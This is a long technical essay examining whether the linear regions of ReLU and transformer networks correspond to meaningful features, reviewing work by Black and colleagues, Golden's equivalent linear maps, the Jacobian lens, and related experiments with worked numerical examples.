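No experiment on a ReLU network can refute the theorem. If someone measured a slope that changed inside a region, the cause would be a bug or a rounding error. The theorem also holds for random weights, so on its own it can't tell us what a network has learned. Claims about learning and meaning need extra hypotheses, and these can fail:

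1. Nearby regions have similar maps.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs that differ in meaning.
3. Inputs of one kind, such as place names, share approximately one map, and different kinds have different maps.
4. Boundaries mark where a feature direction stops meaning the same thing.

Black and colleagues propose all of these except the third, which goes further than they do. They treat a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and one kind of input could fall into many such groups. Balogh also accepts the spline description as a theorem and treats what the regions do in a trained model as an empirical question.

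The hypothesis that nearby regions have similar maps can hold even if the hypothesis that different kinds of input have different maps fails. This would happen if a layer applied almost the same map everywhere.

### How much does one switch change the map?

In a single ReLU layer, turning unit i on adds the term v_i w_iᵀ to the region's matrix, and turning it off removes that term. Here w_i is the vector of the unit's input weights and v_i is the vector of its output weights. The term has rank one, so it depends only on the input's component along w_i, and its output always lies along v_i.

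To compare two maps, Black and colleagues suggest the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single unit's term, this norm is ‖v_i‖‖w_i‖. If two regions differ in a set S of units, then

A − A′ = Σ s_i v_i w_iᵀ, summed over the units in S

‖A − A′‖² = Σ Σ s_i s_j (v_i·v_j)(w_i·w_j), summed over all pairs i, j in S

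where s_i is 1 if unit i is on only in the first region and −1 if it is on only in the second. The gap is at most the sum of the individual norms. If the terms are perpendicular to each other, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

In the two-unit network f, the terms have norms √2 and 2√2, so crossing the diagonal changes the map twice as much as crossing the other line. Opposite wedges differ in both units, and the difference between their maps has norm √(2 + 8), or about 3.2.

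A few large units can affect the matrix more than many small ones. Suppose one unit's term has norm 10 and 99 others each have norm 0.1. Switching the large unit changes the matrix by 10. Switching all 99 small units changes it by at most 9.9, and by only about 1 if their terms are perpendicular. Black and colleagues assume that no unit has unusually large weights when they argue that similar patterns give similar maps.

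Terms can also cancel, so two regions can differ in every unit and still have the same map. The tent function g is zero to the left of 0, where all three units are off, and zero to the right of 2, where all three are on. Its two sloping pieces differ in only one unit, but their slopes are 1 and −1.

### Why depth weakens the guarantee

In a deep network, a unit's term also depends on the layers before and after it, so the same switch can have different effects in different places. Armenta (2026) proves in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that the matrices at the two ends of a straight path differ by a sum of rank-one terms, one for each boundary crossing. The proof assumes that the path crosses boundaries one at a time and never touches one without crossing it. The number of units that are on at one endpoint and off at the other is only a lower bound on the number of crossings, because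 a unit can switch on and then off again along the path.

The two-layer sawtooth T(T(x)) shows how misleading the count can be:

| x | First-layer pattern | Second-layer pattern | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 0.6 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 0.9 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | −4 |

The activation patterns at inputs 0.1 and 0.9 differ in one unit, while those at 0.1 and 0.6 differ in two, even though 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Yet the slope at 0.1 is the same as at 0.6 and opposite to the slope at 0.9. *The Space Between* (2025) describes this kind of symmetry in general. Anyone testing the first hypothesis therefore has to specify whether "nearby" means close in space or similar in activation pattern.

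A single switch can also have no effect. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that two regions differing in one unit never have the same slope, and states that this holds for almost all weights. The network p is a counterexample, because both regions below its bent line keep the zero map after any small change to the weights. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that the largest changes occur when the switching unit is in the narrowest layer.

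Even inputs that are close together can have unrelated maps. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) studies the gradients of ReLU networks with random weights. With one hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually with the input. In deeper networks without skip connections, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the depth, and the gradient comes to resemble white noise. If trained deep networks have similar maps in nearby regions, training or the architecture must be responsible.

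A small transformer offers a partial test. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines a one-layer ReLU transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number by points on circles, with a different frequency for each circle. At each point of a 128-by-128 grid, the study measures how the local map distorts a small circle, then compares neighbouring points:

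| | Frequency 14 | Frequency 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same activation pattern | 62.8% | 22.8% |
| Median change in distortion, same pattern | 0.0000 | 0.0261 |
| Median change in distortion, different patterns | 0.0558 | 0.0355 |
| Rank correlation between change and number of differing units | 0.73 | 0.28 |

The largest 1% of changes all occurred between points with different patterns. But the number of differing units predicted the size of the change well at one frequency and poorly at the other. The map can also change without any unit switching, because it includes attention.

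### Similar compared with what?

Two maps can look alike just because they come from the same layer. Suppose a ReLU layer has 3,072 units, each contributing a term to the layer's matrix, and these terms are perpendicular and equal in norm. If half the units are on for each input, two inputs with unrelated patterns still share about 768 of their 1,536 active units, so their matrices, treated as vectors, have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If two patterns differ in 1% of the units, the difference between their matrices has a norm 14% as large as that of either matrix.

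Including the skip connection raises the similarity further, because it adds the identity matrix to both maps. If two 768-by-768 matrices have norm 10 and are perpendicular to each other and to the identity, their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the identity to each raises it to 0.88.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computes 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and finds substantial alignment between their main output directions for arbitrary inputs. High similarity between the maps for two place names would therefore mean little without a baseline, such as the similarity between the maps for a place name and a verb.

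The first hypothesis would gain support if the maps for nearby inputs differed much less than the maps for distant inputs, and if the difference grew steadily with distance. If the maps for neighbouring inputs differed as much as those for random pairs, the hypothesis would be false for the model tested.

### Do boundaries separate meanings?

Black and colleagues expect more units to switch on or off between inputs that differ in meaning, because such inputs contain different features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap, and units have to switch off to stop one feature from triggering the response to another.

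Inputs that differ in meaning also tend to be further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries. Black and colleagues therefore measure density, dividing the number of differing units by the straight-line distance. This doesn't fully remove the effect of distance. In a layer with random weights and no biases, a unit separates two inputs of equal length with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. The distance between the inputs is proportional to 2 sin(θ/2). The density is therefore 10% higher at 90° than at 30°, because the longer path passes closer to the origin, where all the boundaries meet. An untrained network could therefore show slightly denser boundaries between unrelated inputs.

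A fair test would compare pairs of inputs that differ in meaning with pairs that are similar in meaning, matched for length and distance, in both a trained and an untrained network. The results would support the hypothesis if region boundaries were denser between inputs with different meanings, but only in the trained network. The hypothesis would fail if the difference disappeared after matching or was just as large with random weights.

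Like the number of regions, density is a poor measure of how much the function changes. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* follows 1,024 closed paths through the input space of image classifiers, each made by shifting a training image in a small circle. Along each path, it counts the regions and measures how far the output departs from straight lines between successive images. The rank correlation between region density and this departure ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. When the networks had to memorise wrong labels, the departure grew on at least 99% of paths in both architectures tested, but region density fell on practically every path in VGG8 and rose on most paths in ResNet18. Finding more region boundaries between cats and dogs would therefore not show that the network applies different maps to them.

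### Does each kind of input have its own map?

Each region probably contains too few tokens to test the view by fitting an affine map to them. A general affine map on 768 inputs has 769 unknowns for each output, so we need at least 769 tokens to determine it, but counting regions gives an estimate of about one token per region.

We could instead compute each token's map from the weights and compare the maps. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is simple in a ReLU network, where the region's matrix is the Jacobian. In a GELU model, we have to choose between the Jacobian and a matrix computed with the gates held fixed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds the gates fixed for whole language models and gets a different set of matrices for every input sequence.

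The other alternative is to fit one map to a group of tokens from many regions. This tests a different claim, because a map can reproduce the outputs closely without resembling any region's map. For example, the ten-layer sawtooth divided by 1,000 has values between 0 and 0.001, so the zero map fits it to within 0.001, but its slope in every region is 1.024 or −1.024. Armenta proves more generally that two networks can have almost identical outputs everywhere while their maps at a given non-zero input are arbitrarily far apart.

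A fitted map can have a high R² even when the outputs are pure noise. With 768 inputs and n tokens, the average R² on the tokens used for fitting would be 768/(n − 1), or 0.77 for 1,000 tokens. Splitting the data into smaller groups raises this figure, so only R² on new tokens shows whether the map fits. When Balogh split function words into as many as 16 groups and fitted polynomials to the nonlinear part of a layer's output, the fit improved with more groups, but R² on new tokens stayed negative.

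Even a good score on new tokens doesn't show that the groups follow the network's regions, because any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range of inputs. For example, x² has no linear regions, and the best straight line for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an R² of 0. If we split the inputs at zero and fit a line to each half, R² rises to 0.94.

A cluster of tokens usually covers many regions. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, sorted the training points of a small ReLU network into 30 clusters by activation pattern, and noted that a cluster can span several neighbouring regions. Clustering by position in the input space doesn't use the units' boundaries. Finding related words in a cluster shows that they lie close together or activate similar units, but not that their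 maps agree.

The most direct test is to fit one map to place names and another to verbs, then use each in place of the layer on new tokens of both kinds. The result supports the hypothesis if each map preserves the model's predictions for its own kind and damages them for the other. If a single map fitted to both kinds does as well as the separate ones, the kinds don't need their own maps. If neither the separate maps nor the shared one preserves the predictions, tokens of the same kind don't share a map.

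### When does a direction lose its meaning?

A *feature direction* is a direction in activation space that seems to represent one property, such as how furry an animal looks. Black and colleagues predict that as we scale an activation vector, the predicted class tends to change where the vector crosses many boundaries between linear regions.

The predicted class is an awkward measure, though, because it can change inside a single region. If we scale a vector by t without leaving its region, each class's score is a straight-line function of t. For example, if two classes have scores of 2t and t + 3, the second score is higher until t = 3 and the first is higher after that, although no unit has switched and the direction affects both scores as before.

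We can instead track Ad, where A is the local linear map and d is a direction. Ad describes how a small step along d affects the outputs. In a ReLU network, the theorem guarantees that Ad changes only at region boundaries. The hypothesis makes the further prediction that Ad changes little where boundaries are sparse and substantially where they are dense. This prediction would be false if a few isolated crossings caused most of the change, or if Ad barely changed where boundaries are dense. In a transformer, normalisation largely cancels any scaling of the whole residual stream, so the test should change the component along one direction relative to the rest.

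### Untrained networks and shuffled data

An untrained network also has regions, boundaries and region-specific maps, so the features it shares with a trained one aren't evidence of learning. But randomising a whole language model also changes the inputs that reach each layer, so to find out what one layer has learned, we can randomise only that layer and keep the earlier ones as they are. The share of units that are on should also stay about the same, since the earlier calculation shows that this share affects how similar the maps look.

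We can shuffle the tokens' group labels, keeping the group sizes the same, and refit the maps to measure how much of the improvement comes just from having more maps. This comparison is lenient because real kinds of token are usually compact in the input space, which makes them easier to fit than the scattered shuffled groups. A stricter comparison would use compact groups that mix different kinds.

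Balogh found a GPT-2 unit that was mutually exclusive with seven others, with an average exclusivity of 95.8%. That figure is less striking than it looks, because 220 of 1,000 random sets of eight units with roughly similar firing rates had higher exclusivity. Balogh's unit also fired steadily less often as more of the other seven were on. None of the random sets matched this pattern, and a randomly initialised GPT-2 didn't show it either.

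In the modular-addition transformer, the median distortion fell from 0.94 before training to 0.39 after it. Twenty random planes through the trained network's input space had a typical distortion of 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.44 for the planes of the five frequencies that the network uses. However, three of the random planes fell within that range, and the random planes were also more skewed to begin with, which could account for some of the difference. At one point during training, the distortion at an input was almost uncorrelated with how strongly the model favoured the right answer there, with no frequency's correlation exceeding 0.026 in magnitude across 8,939 held-out inputs.

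## How is the linear map for a single input computed, and what has it shown?

In a ReLU network, the region's matrix A is the Jacobian, which standard training software can compute without first working out the region. The offset is then c = y − Ax. At (2, 0) in the two-unit network, the output is −3 and the Jacobian is (−1, 3), so the offset is −3 − (−2) = −1, as in the right wedge's map.

A ReLU network with no biases has no offset, so multiplying its Jacobian at an input by that input gives the output exactly. Doubling the input also doubles the output. Researchers used this property to interpret image-denoising networks, and James Golden later extended the idea to language models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. Many open language models also have no biases, but doubling their input doesn't double their output, because they use normalisation, attention and gated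 units.

### Freezing the model at one input

Golden writes every operation in the model as A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. For a given text, he then holds the matrices at the values they take for that text:

1. In each normalisation step, he fixes the divisor, which leaves division by a constant.
2. In each attention head, he fixes the attention weights, which makes the output linear in the head's input.
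3. In each feed-forward layer, he fixes the gate. In a SwiGLU unit this means fixing SiLU(g), so the unit outputs a constant times u.
4. He differentiates the model's final vector with respect to each input token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token.

The software still computes every term as usual, so the model's output doesn't change. It only treats the fixed terms as constants when it differentiates. Every remaining step is linear and has no offset, so the whole chain is linear too. The result is one matrix per input token:

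y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + J_k⁺x_k

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, and together they form the equivalent linear map.

RMSNorm shows how the frozen map differs from the true Jacobian. At (3, 4) the root mean square is 3.54, so RMSNorm outputs (0.85, 1.13). The frozen map divides by 3.54 and gives the same answer. The true Jacobian times (3, 4) is (0, 0), because scaling the input has no effect on RMSNorm's output. If the input doubles, the frozen map wrongly predicts that the output doubles too, while the Jacobian correctly predicts no change. Similarly, multiplying a GELU unit's input by its gate value gives the correct output, but predicting how that output responds to a small change in input requires the slope.

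In Golden's tests, the frozen matrices reproduced the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The true Jacobian's reconstruction was much less accurate. He showed this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

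The tiny error confirms that the code is right, but it isn't evidence of what the model has learned, because the match follows from algebra and would be just as good with random weights. For any function and any non-zero input x with output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. Any evidence about the model has to come from the contents of the matrices.

### What the singular vectors decode to

Golden decodes each matrix's input and output directions (its singular vectors) into words. He decodes output directions with the model's output matrix, and input directions by finding the most similar token embeddings.

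For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions of its linear map decode to "most", "first" and other plausible next words. The input directions decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to some words with no clear link to the text. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", the matrices for early layers do not decode to intelligible words. Words about bridges, highways and exits appear by layer 25, and the predicted word becomes prominent only in later layers.

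Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. For "The broken", one of Qwen's secondary output directions decodes to the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. He found related non-English words in Qwen's decoded output for 38 of the 100 phrases, but they were largely absent from Llama's. These patterns come from reading lists of decoded words, so they are more useful as leads than as measurements.

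A few directions dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values (the stretch factors) divided by the largest one squared. For the first token, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in Llama, out of thousands of possible dimensions. A stable rank this low means one direction accounts for most of the matrix's squared size, but the others may still be used. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred singular values of 1 also has a stable rank of 1.01. The first token is also unusual, since its matrix tends to be much larger than those of other tokens.

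As a further test, Golden computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied them to the embeddings of a new text, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B's response to a prompt about a trip to Arizona included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. Another possible explanation is that one output direction dominates each matrix. The matrix would then map almost any text's embeddings close to that direction, and mixing in the result would have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector. The three published examples don't distinguish between these explanations.

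Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, because the map is exact only at the input where he computed it. He expects the map to be extremely different a short distance away, because the function curves so strongly. He argues that this matters less for language models than for other networks, since real text only supplies embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. That is a fair defence of using the method to explain one prediction, but it doesn't help answer whether different texts share a map, because the method computes a new set of matrices for each text.

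### Averaging the true Jacobian

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took almost the opposite approach. Instead of an exact map for one text, they computed one approximate map for all texts. Their *Jacobian lens* starts from the true Jacobian, which describes how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, and averages it:

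J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they use this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the model's output matrix, so the result is a ranking of the tokens that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream associated with one token. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the researchers took the derivative only up to the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

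The older *logit lens* is equivalent to the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ set to the identity. The *tuned lens* fits an affine map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to infer a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concept highest on all six sets. It beat the other two even when the Jacobian was averaged over only 10 texts.

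### Does the lens change what the model says?

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this kind of swap on a larger scale:

| What they swapped | Model | Target answer ranked first |
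|---|---|---|
| The hidden step in 50 two-step factual prompts | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| A concept named in the prompt, across 16 questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 |
| The same, at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 |

The last two rows test whether one direction works in many contexts. For instance, the same swap from France to China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

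Swapping the hidden step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the hidden step. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", and the swap just inserted the new answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a separate vector for each hidden concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

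Some computations don't depend on these directions. After a swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet 4.5 named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### Where the lens fails

Nearly a third of the two-step swaps failed even on the larger models, and swapping number words worked poorly. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words. Some readouts make no sense to people, and most are noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing to read out or whether the average map fails there.

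For our question, the Jacobian lens's most important failure is that it approximates the layers it replaces poorly. Of the three lenses, it was the worst at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because a lens trained to predict the output tends to skip the intermediate steps. But because the Jacobian lens predicts the output poorly, their results give no reason to think the later layers are close to one linear map.

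Anthropic also asked for a public review of the work. The outside reviewers reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 texts. They judged the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and expected it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. They were also wary of experiments that remove a word's direction and then sample a long response, since the model's behavior may change only because it no longer writes that word.

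### What survives an average

If the Jacobians for different texts were completely unrelated, averaging them would leave almost nothing. The lens works, so they must have something in common, though the common part can be small.

Suppose half of all inputs have the Jacobian diag(1, 3), which multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, and the other half have diag(1, −3). The average is diag(1, 0). A lens built from this average would give the correct value for the first coordinate but zero for the second, which accounts for 90% of the sum of squared entries in each matrix. The average therefore works for the part the two maps share, even though the maps are very different.

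Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a general result. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where:

- a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on later positions
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next
- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, measures how similar the effect is in different texts.

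Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the first coordinate has a context coherence of 1 and the second has 0. The lens therefore favours directions with large, steady effects that don't depend on context. A document's topic should score well on steadiness, while a word's part of speech should not.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens directions active at any moment explain at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. This figure doesn't measure the share of the model's behaviour that is common to all texts. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the two quantities are unrelated, because a direction the average keeps can explain almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it.

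Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one test, a key symbol determined whether the next observation had its normal meaning or the opposite one. When both meanings were equally likely, the ideal predictor's effects cancelled out when averaged, so its context coherence was 0, but the trained transformer's was much higher. They suggest that transformers may have a bias towards treating information the same way in every context, which would work against region-specific maps. So far the evidence for this bias comes from a two-layer model.

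An average Jacobian can also differ from the best linear fit. Stein's lemma shows that the two are equal when the inputs are Gaussian. Hidden states in language models are far from Gaussian, as Ostrow and colleagues point out, so the lens doesn't show how well a linear surrogate would fit.

### How much do the maps vary between inputs?

Ostrow and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of four open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle block to the last block. The inputs were 96 texts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, code, recipes, poems and contracts. Each Jacobian measured how a change at one token's position in the middle block affected the next token's position in the last block. Skip connections don't carry information between positions, so they don't add the identity to all of these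 matrices and make them look alike.

The average Jacobian fell outside the group of individual Jacobians, both when the matrices were plotted by their singular values and when they were plotted by their main input and output directions. The maps clearly vary, but these plots don't show how much, because many small differences can also put an average outside the group.

In a second experiment, Ostrow and colleagues looked for the part of the map that different texts share. They computed the lens from Wikipedia articles, took its 50 strongest input directions, and measured their effects on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, these directions had more consistent effects across texts than random directions did. The consistency fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, and it fell fastest in Qwen3-14B, the largest model. So part of the map carries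 over from Wikipedia to other kinds of text, and it seems to occupy only a limited number of directions. This fits the alignment between Jacobians that *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering* found in Gemma-2-2B.

An untrained copy of each model would show how much of this agreement comes merely from sharing one set of weights.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) finds that, within a single context, a linear model with only 32 dimensions reproduces almost perfectly how sensitive GPT-2 Large's output is to vectors added at each layer. The agreement improved with model size. Each context has its own linear model, so the result is compatible with either one map shared across contexts or very different maps.

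Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and measured how the activation changed with the blend, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved from one country's value to the other's roughly in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's value and then switched abruptly to the other's. A single affine map would have kept the movement proportional, so the local map must change sharply along the way. But blended embeddings never occur in real text, and the two original inputs could still have similar maps even if the map between them is very different.

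Longer outputs are harder to interpret. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings and followed the model as it generated its answer. Runs that started close together diverged in sudden jumps. Attention and feed-forward layers amplified small changes, while normalisation and skip connections dampened them. But the jumps don't necessarily come from abrupt changes in the local map, because once two runs produce different words, each continues from a different text.

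None of these comparisons groups the maps by kind of input, though the 768 Jacobians for each model would allow it. If kinds of text have their own maps, two Jacobians from recipes should be more alike than one from a recipe and one from a contract, even when both pairs of inputs are the same distance apart in the residual stream. It would also be useful to report the squared size of the average Jacobian divided by the average squared size of the individual Jacobians. This ratio is 0.1 in the example with diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3), and it would be 1 if every input had the same map.

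## Do region boundaries follow differences in meaning?

The first systematic test dates from 2022. Black and colleagues, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted it on the Alignment Forum in September and released it as a paper in November. They made three predictions and tested them on GPT-2 Small and on an image classifier called InceptionV1:

1. A direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with only one meaning.
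2. Boundaries are denser between inputs that differ in meaning.
3. Scaling an activation changes the predicted class where boundaries are dense.

They concluded that the evidence supported the first two predictions and partly supported the third. Only the first was tried on a language model.

### Clusters with a single meaning

Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to look for groups of regions with a single meaning. In GPT-2 Small, each point was a token, represented by the 3,072 inputs to a layer's GELU units. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning. For example, some from InceptionV1 contained a single type of animal, and some from GPT-2's later layers contained DNA strings or particular emotional states.

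They then clustered the activation patterns, using the number of units that differ between two tokens as the distance. These clusters also looked meaningful. One from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one from a later layer collected terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns covering several of the last layers gave clusters for decimal points and spans of time. The researchers judged the clusters by eye and labelled one "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

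These clusters are weak evidence about whether region boundaries follow differences in meaning. The paper notes that any algorithm that groups nearby activations should find clusters that each have a single meaning, because a network is roughly a smooth function and treats nearby inputs alike. Such clusters would therefore appear wherever the boundaries lay.

Clustering the patterns is not a much stronger test, although Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that it worked without the activations' magnitudes. Random boundaries would preserve much of the same information. The share of random, bias-free units that separate two vectors depends only on the angle between them, so we could estimate that angle from 3,072 such units with a typical error of under two degrees. Clustering by pattern would then be almost the same as clustering by angle. The patterns of trained units do carry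 information about language. Balogh found, for example, that they track grammatical categories in GPT-2 Small. But we would need to compare them with a layer with random weights to see how much of the clustering comes from training.

A reader on the forum asked whether the team had clustered whole vectors or the values along one direction. They had clustered whole vectors, and the reader thought it unsurprising that tokens with similar meanings have similar vectors. The evidence would have been much stronger if the values along one direction had split into separate clusters, each with its own meaning.

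The paper contains something close to that test. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of directions with non-negative weights, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. They checked which pattern clusters lined up with each direction. Most directions seemed to have one meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1, whereas on a strong version of their view even these directions should cross many boundaries and mean different things at different magnitudes.

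They inferred that the maps in different regions of a layer must be similar enough for some directions to keep their meaning in all of them. That may be right, but they didn't compute any maps. They judged a direction's meaning by the inputs that align with it, which doesn't show what the layer does with those inputs. They also measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, so the test couldn't directly show whether a direction's meaning changes with magnitude.

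### Images of the same class and of different classes

Black and colleagues tested only the second prediction statistically. For pairs of images, they took the activations at one layer of InceptionV1 and counted the units, from that layer to the output, whose on/off states differed. This count per unit of distance, called the density, was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network didn't show this difference.

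The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues expected this because early layers represent lines and curves, which two pictures of dogs may not share, while later layers represent features such as fur and faces.

The effect is small, though, and is visible in the chart only because the axis starts at 80% of the average density. The tiny p-value mostly reflects the number of pairs. It probably overstates the certainty, since the test treats the pairs as independent even though the same image can appear in many of them.

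Geometry could also explain part of the difference. Even random boundaries can be slightly denser between vectors that are further apart, and images of different classes usually are further apart. An untrained network would normally reveal this effect, but this one was a poor control because, according to an appendix, its activations converged on the same output for different images. Pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes were then probably about equally far apart, in which case distance could not have produced a difference in density between them.

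Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activation to another's and measured the density along the way. In the example they plot, from an early layer, the path passed through several other classes, and the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most. They call this trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 such paths, the peak in the middle appeared in early layers but flattened in later ones. This fits poorly with the prediction, because the difference between the two kinds of pairs was largest in the later layers.

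### Scaling an activation vector

To test the third prediction, Black and colleagues scaled activations in InceptionV1 up and down. The density of region boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times. The boundaries therefore seemed to mark only how far an activation can be scaled down before its direction stops meaning the same thing.

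The peak appeared in every direction they tried, including directions made of random noise, so there seems to be a shell of dense boundaries around the origin. They weren't sure why, but suggested it might be because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

There is a simpler explanation. Take a unit in the first layer after the scaled activation, with weights w and bias b. At t times the activation x, its input sum is t(w·x) + b, which is zero at

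t = −b/(w·x)

The unit therefore switches at most once as t grows from zero. It switches far from the origin only if w·x is very small compared with its bias, which is true of few units. Moving ten times further out leaves only about a tenth as many crossings ahead. Few units switch very close to the origin either, because that requires a very large w·x. Most crossings therefore happen at a middle distance, regardless of what the direction means.

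The same reasoning explains the class changes at large input scales. A network has finitely many units, so beyond some scale no more units switch on or off, but the predicted class can still change within a single region.

The untrained network had no peak. Training may have created the shell just by moving the biases away from zero, which has no particular connection with meaning. Networks often start training with all their biases at zero. If this one did, every boundary initially passed through the origin, so scaling couldn't switch any unit.

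### Objections from the forum

One objection was that training a transformer should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. A transformer normalises the residual stream every time a layer reads from it, and the scaling factor depends on all the features present. This rescaling would preserve a feature encoded as a direction, but it could move the vector out of the region that encodes a feature.

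Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, agreed that this seemed reasonable but replied that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, every region extends to infinity and is in effect a set of directions. He added that the layers are still nonlinear, and an explanation probably has to account for that somewhere. His reply is close to exact for a unit right after normalisation, because rescaling the stream can't move a vector across the unit's cone-shaped boundary, so the objection is weaker there than it first appears.

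In the same exchange, Sharkey said that regions matter only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain. The objector answered that the directions view never assumed linear layers. On that view, each layer uses its nonlinearity to make new meaningful directions from existing ones, and interpretability research has to find out how. Since even a random network has regions, they would have to make that work easier to be useful.

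Another reader asked how regions could be used to combine what photos of sunny days have in common with a photo of a duck. With directions, we could add the two vectors. The team called this one of the major open questions. Their clusters put each activation in a single group, which is like allowing it only one feature at a time. They suggested looking for directions among the activation patterns instead, but expected those directions to interfere with one another when added.

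The paper by Black and colleagues offers no way to break a network's description into parts that we can understand separately. On whether regions are worth the extra complexity, they write, "The short answer is that we're not sure."

### Boundaries move during training

The clearest evidence that boundaries gather in meaningful places comes from small classifiers trained for a very long time. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. Throughout training, they counted the unit boundaries crossing a small neighbourhood of each image.

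The count fell at first, then rose as the network fitted its training images. After about 10,000 steps it fell again, and it also fell around random points. An exact drawing of a slice through three training images showed that many of the boundaries had moved to the decision boundary, where the predicted digit changes, leaving large regions around the images. The network became more resistant to adversarial attacks in the same period.

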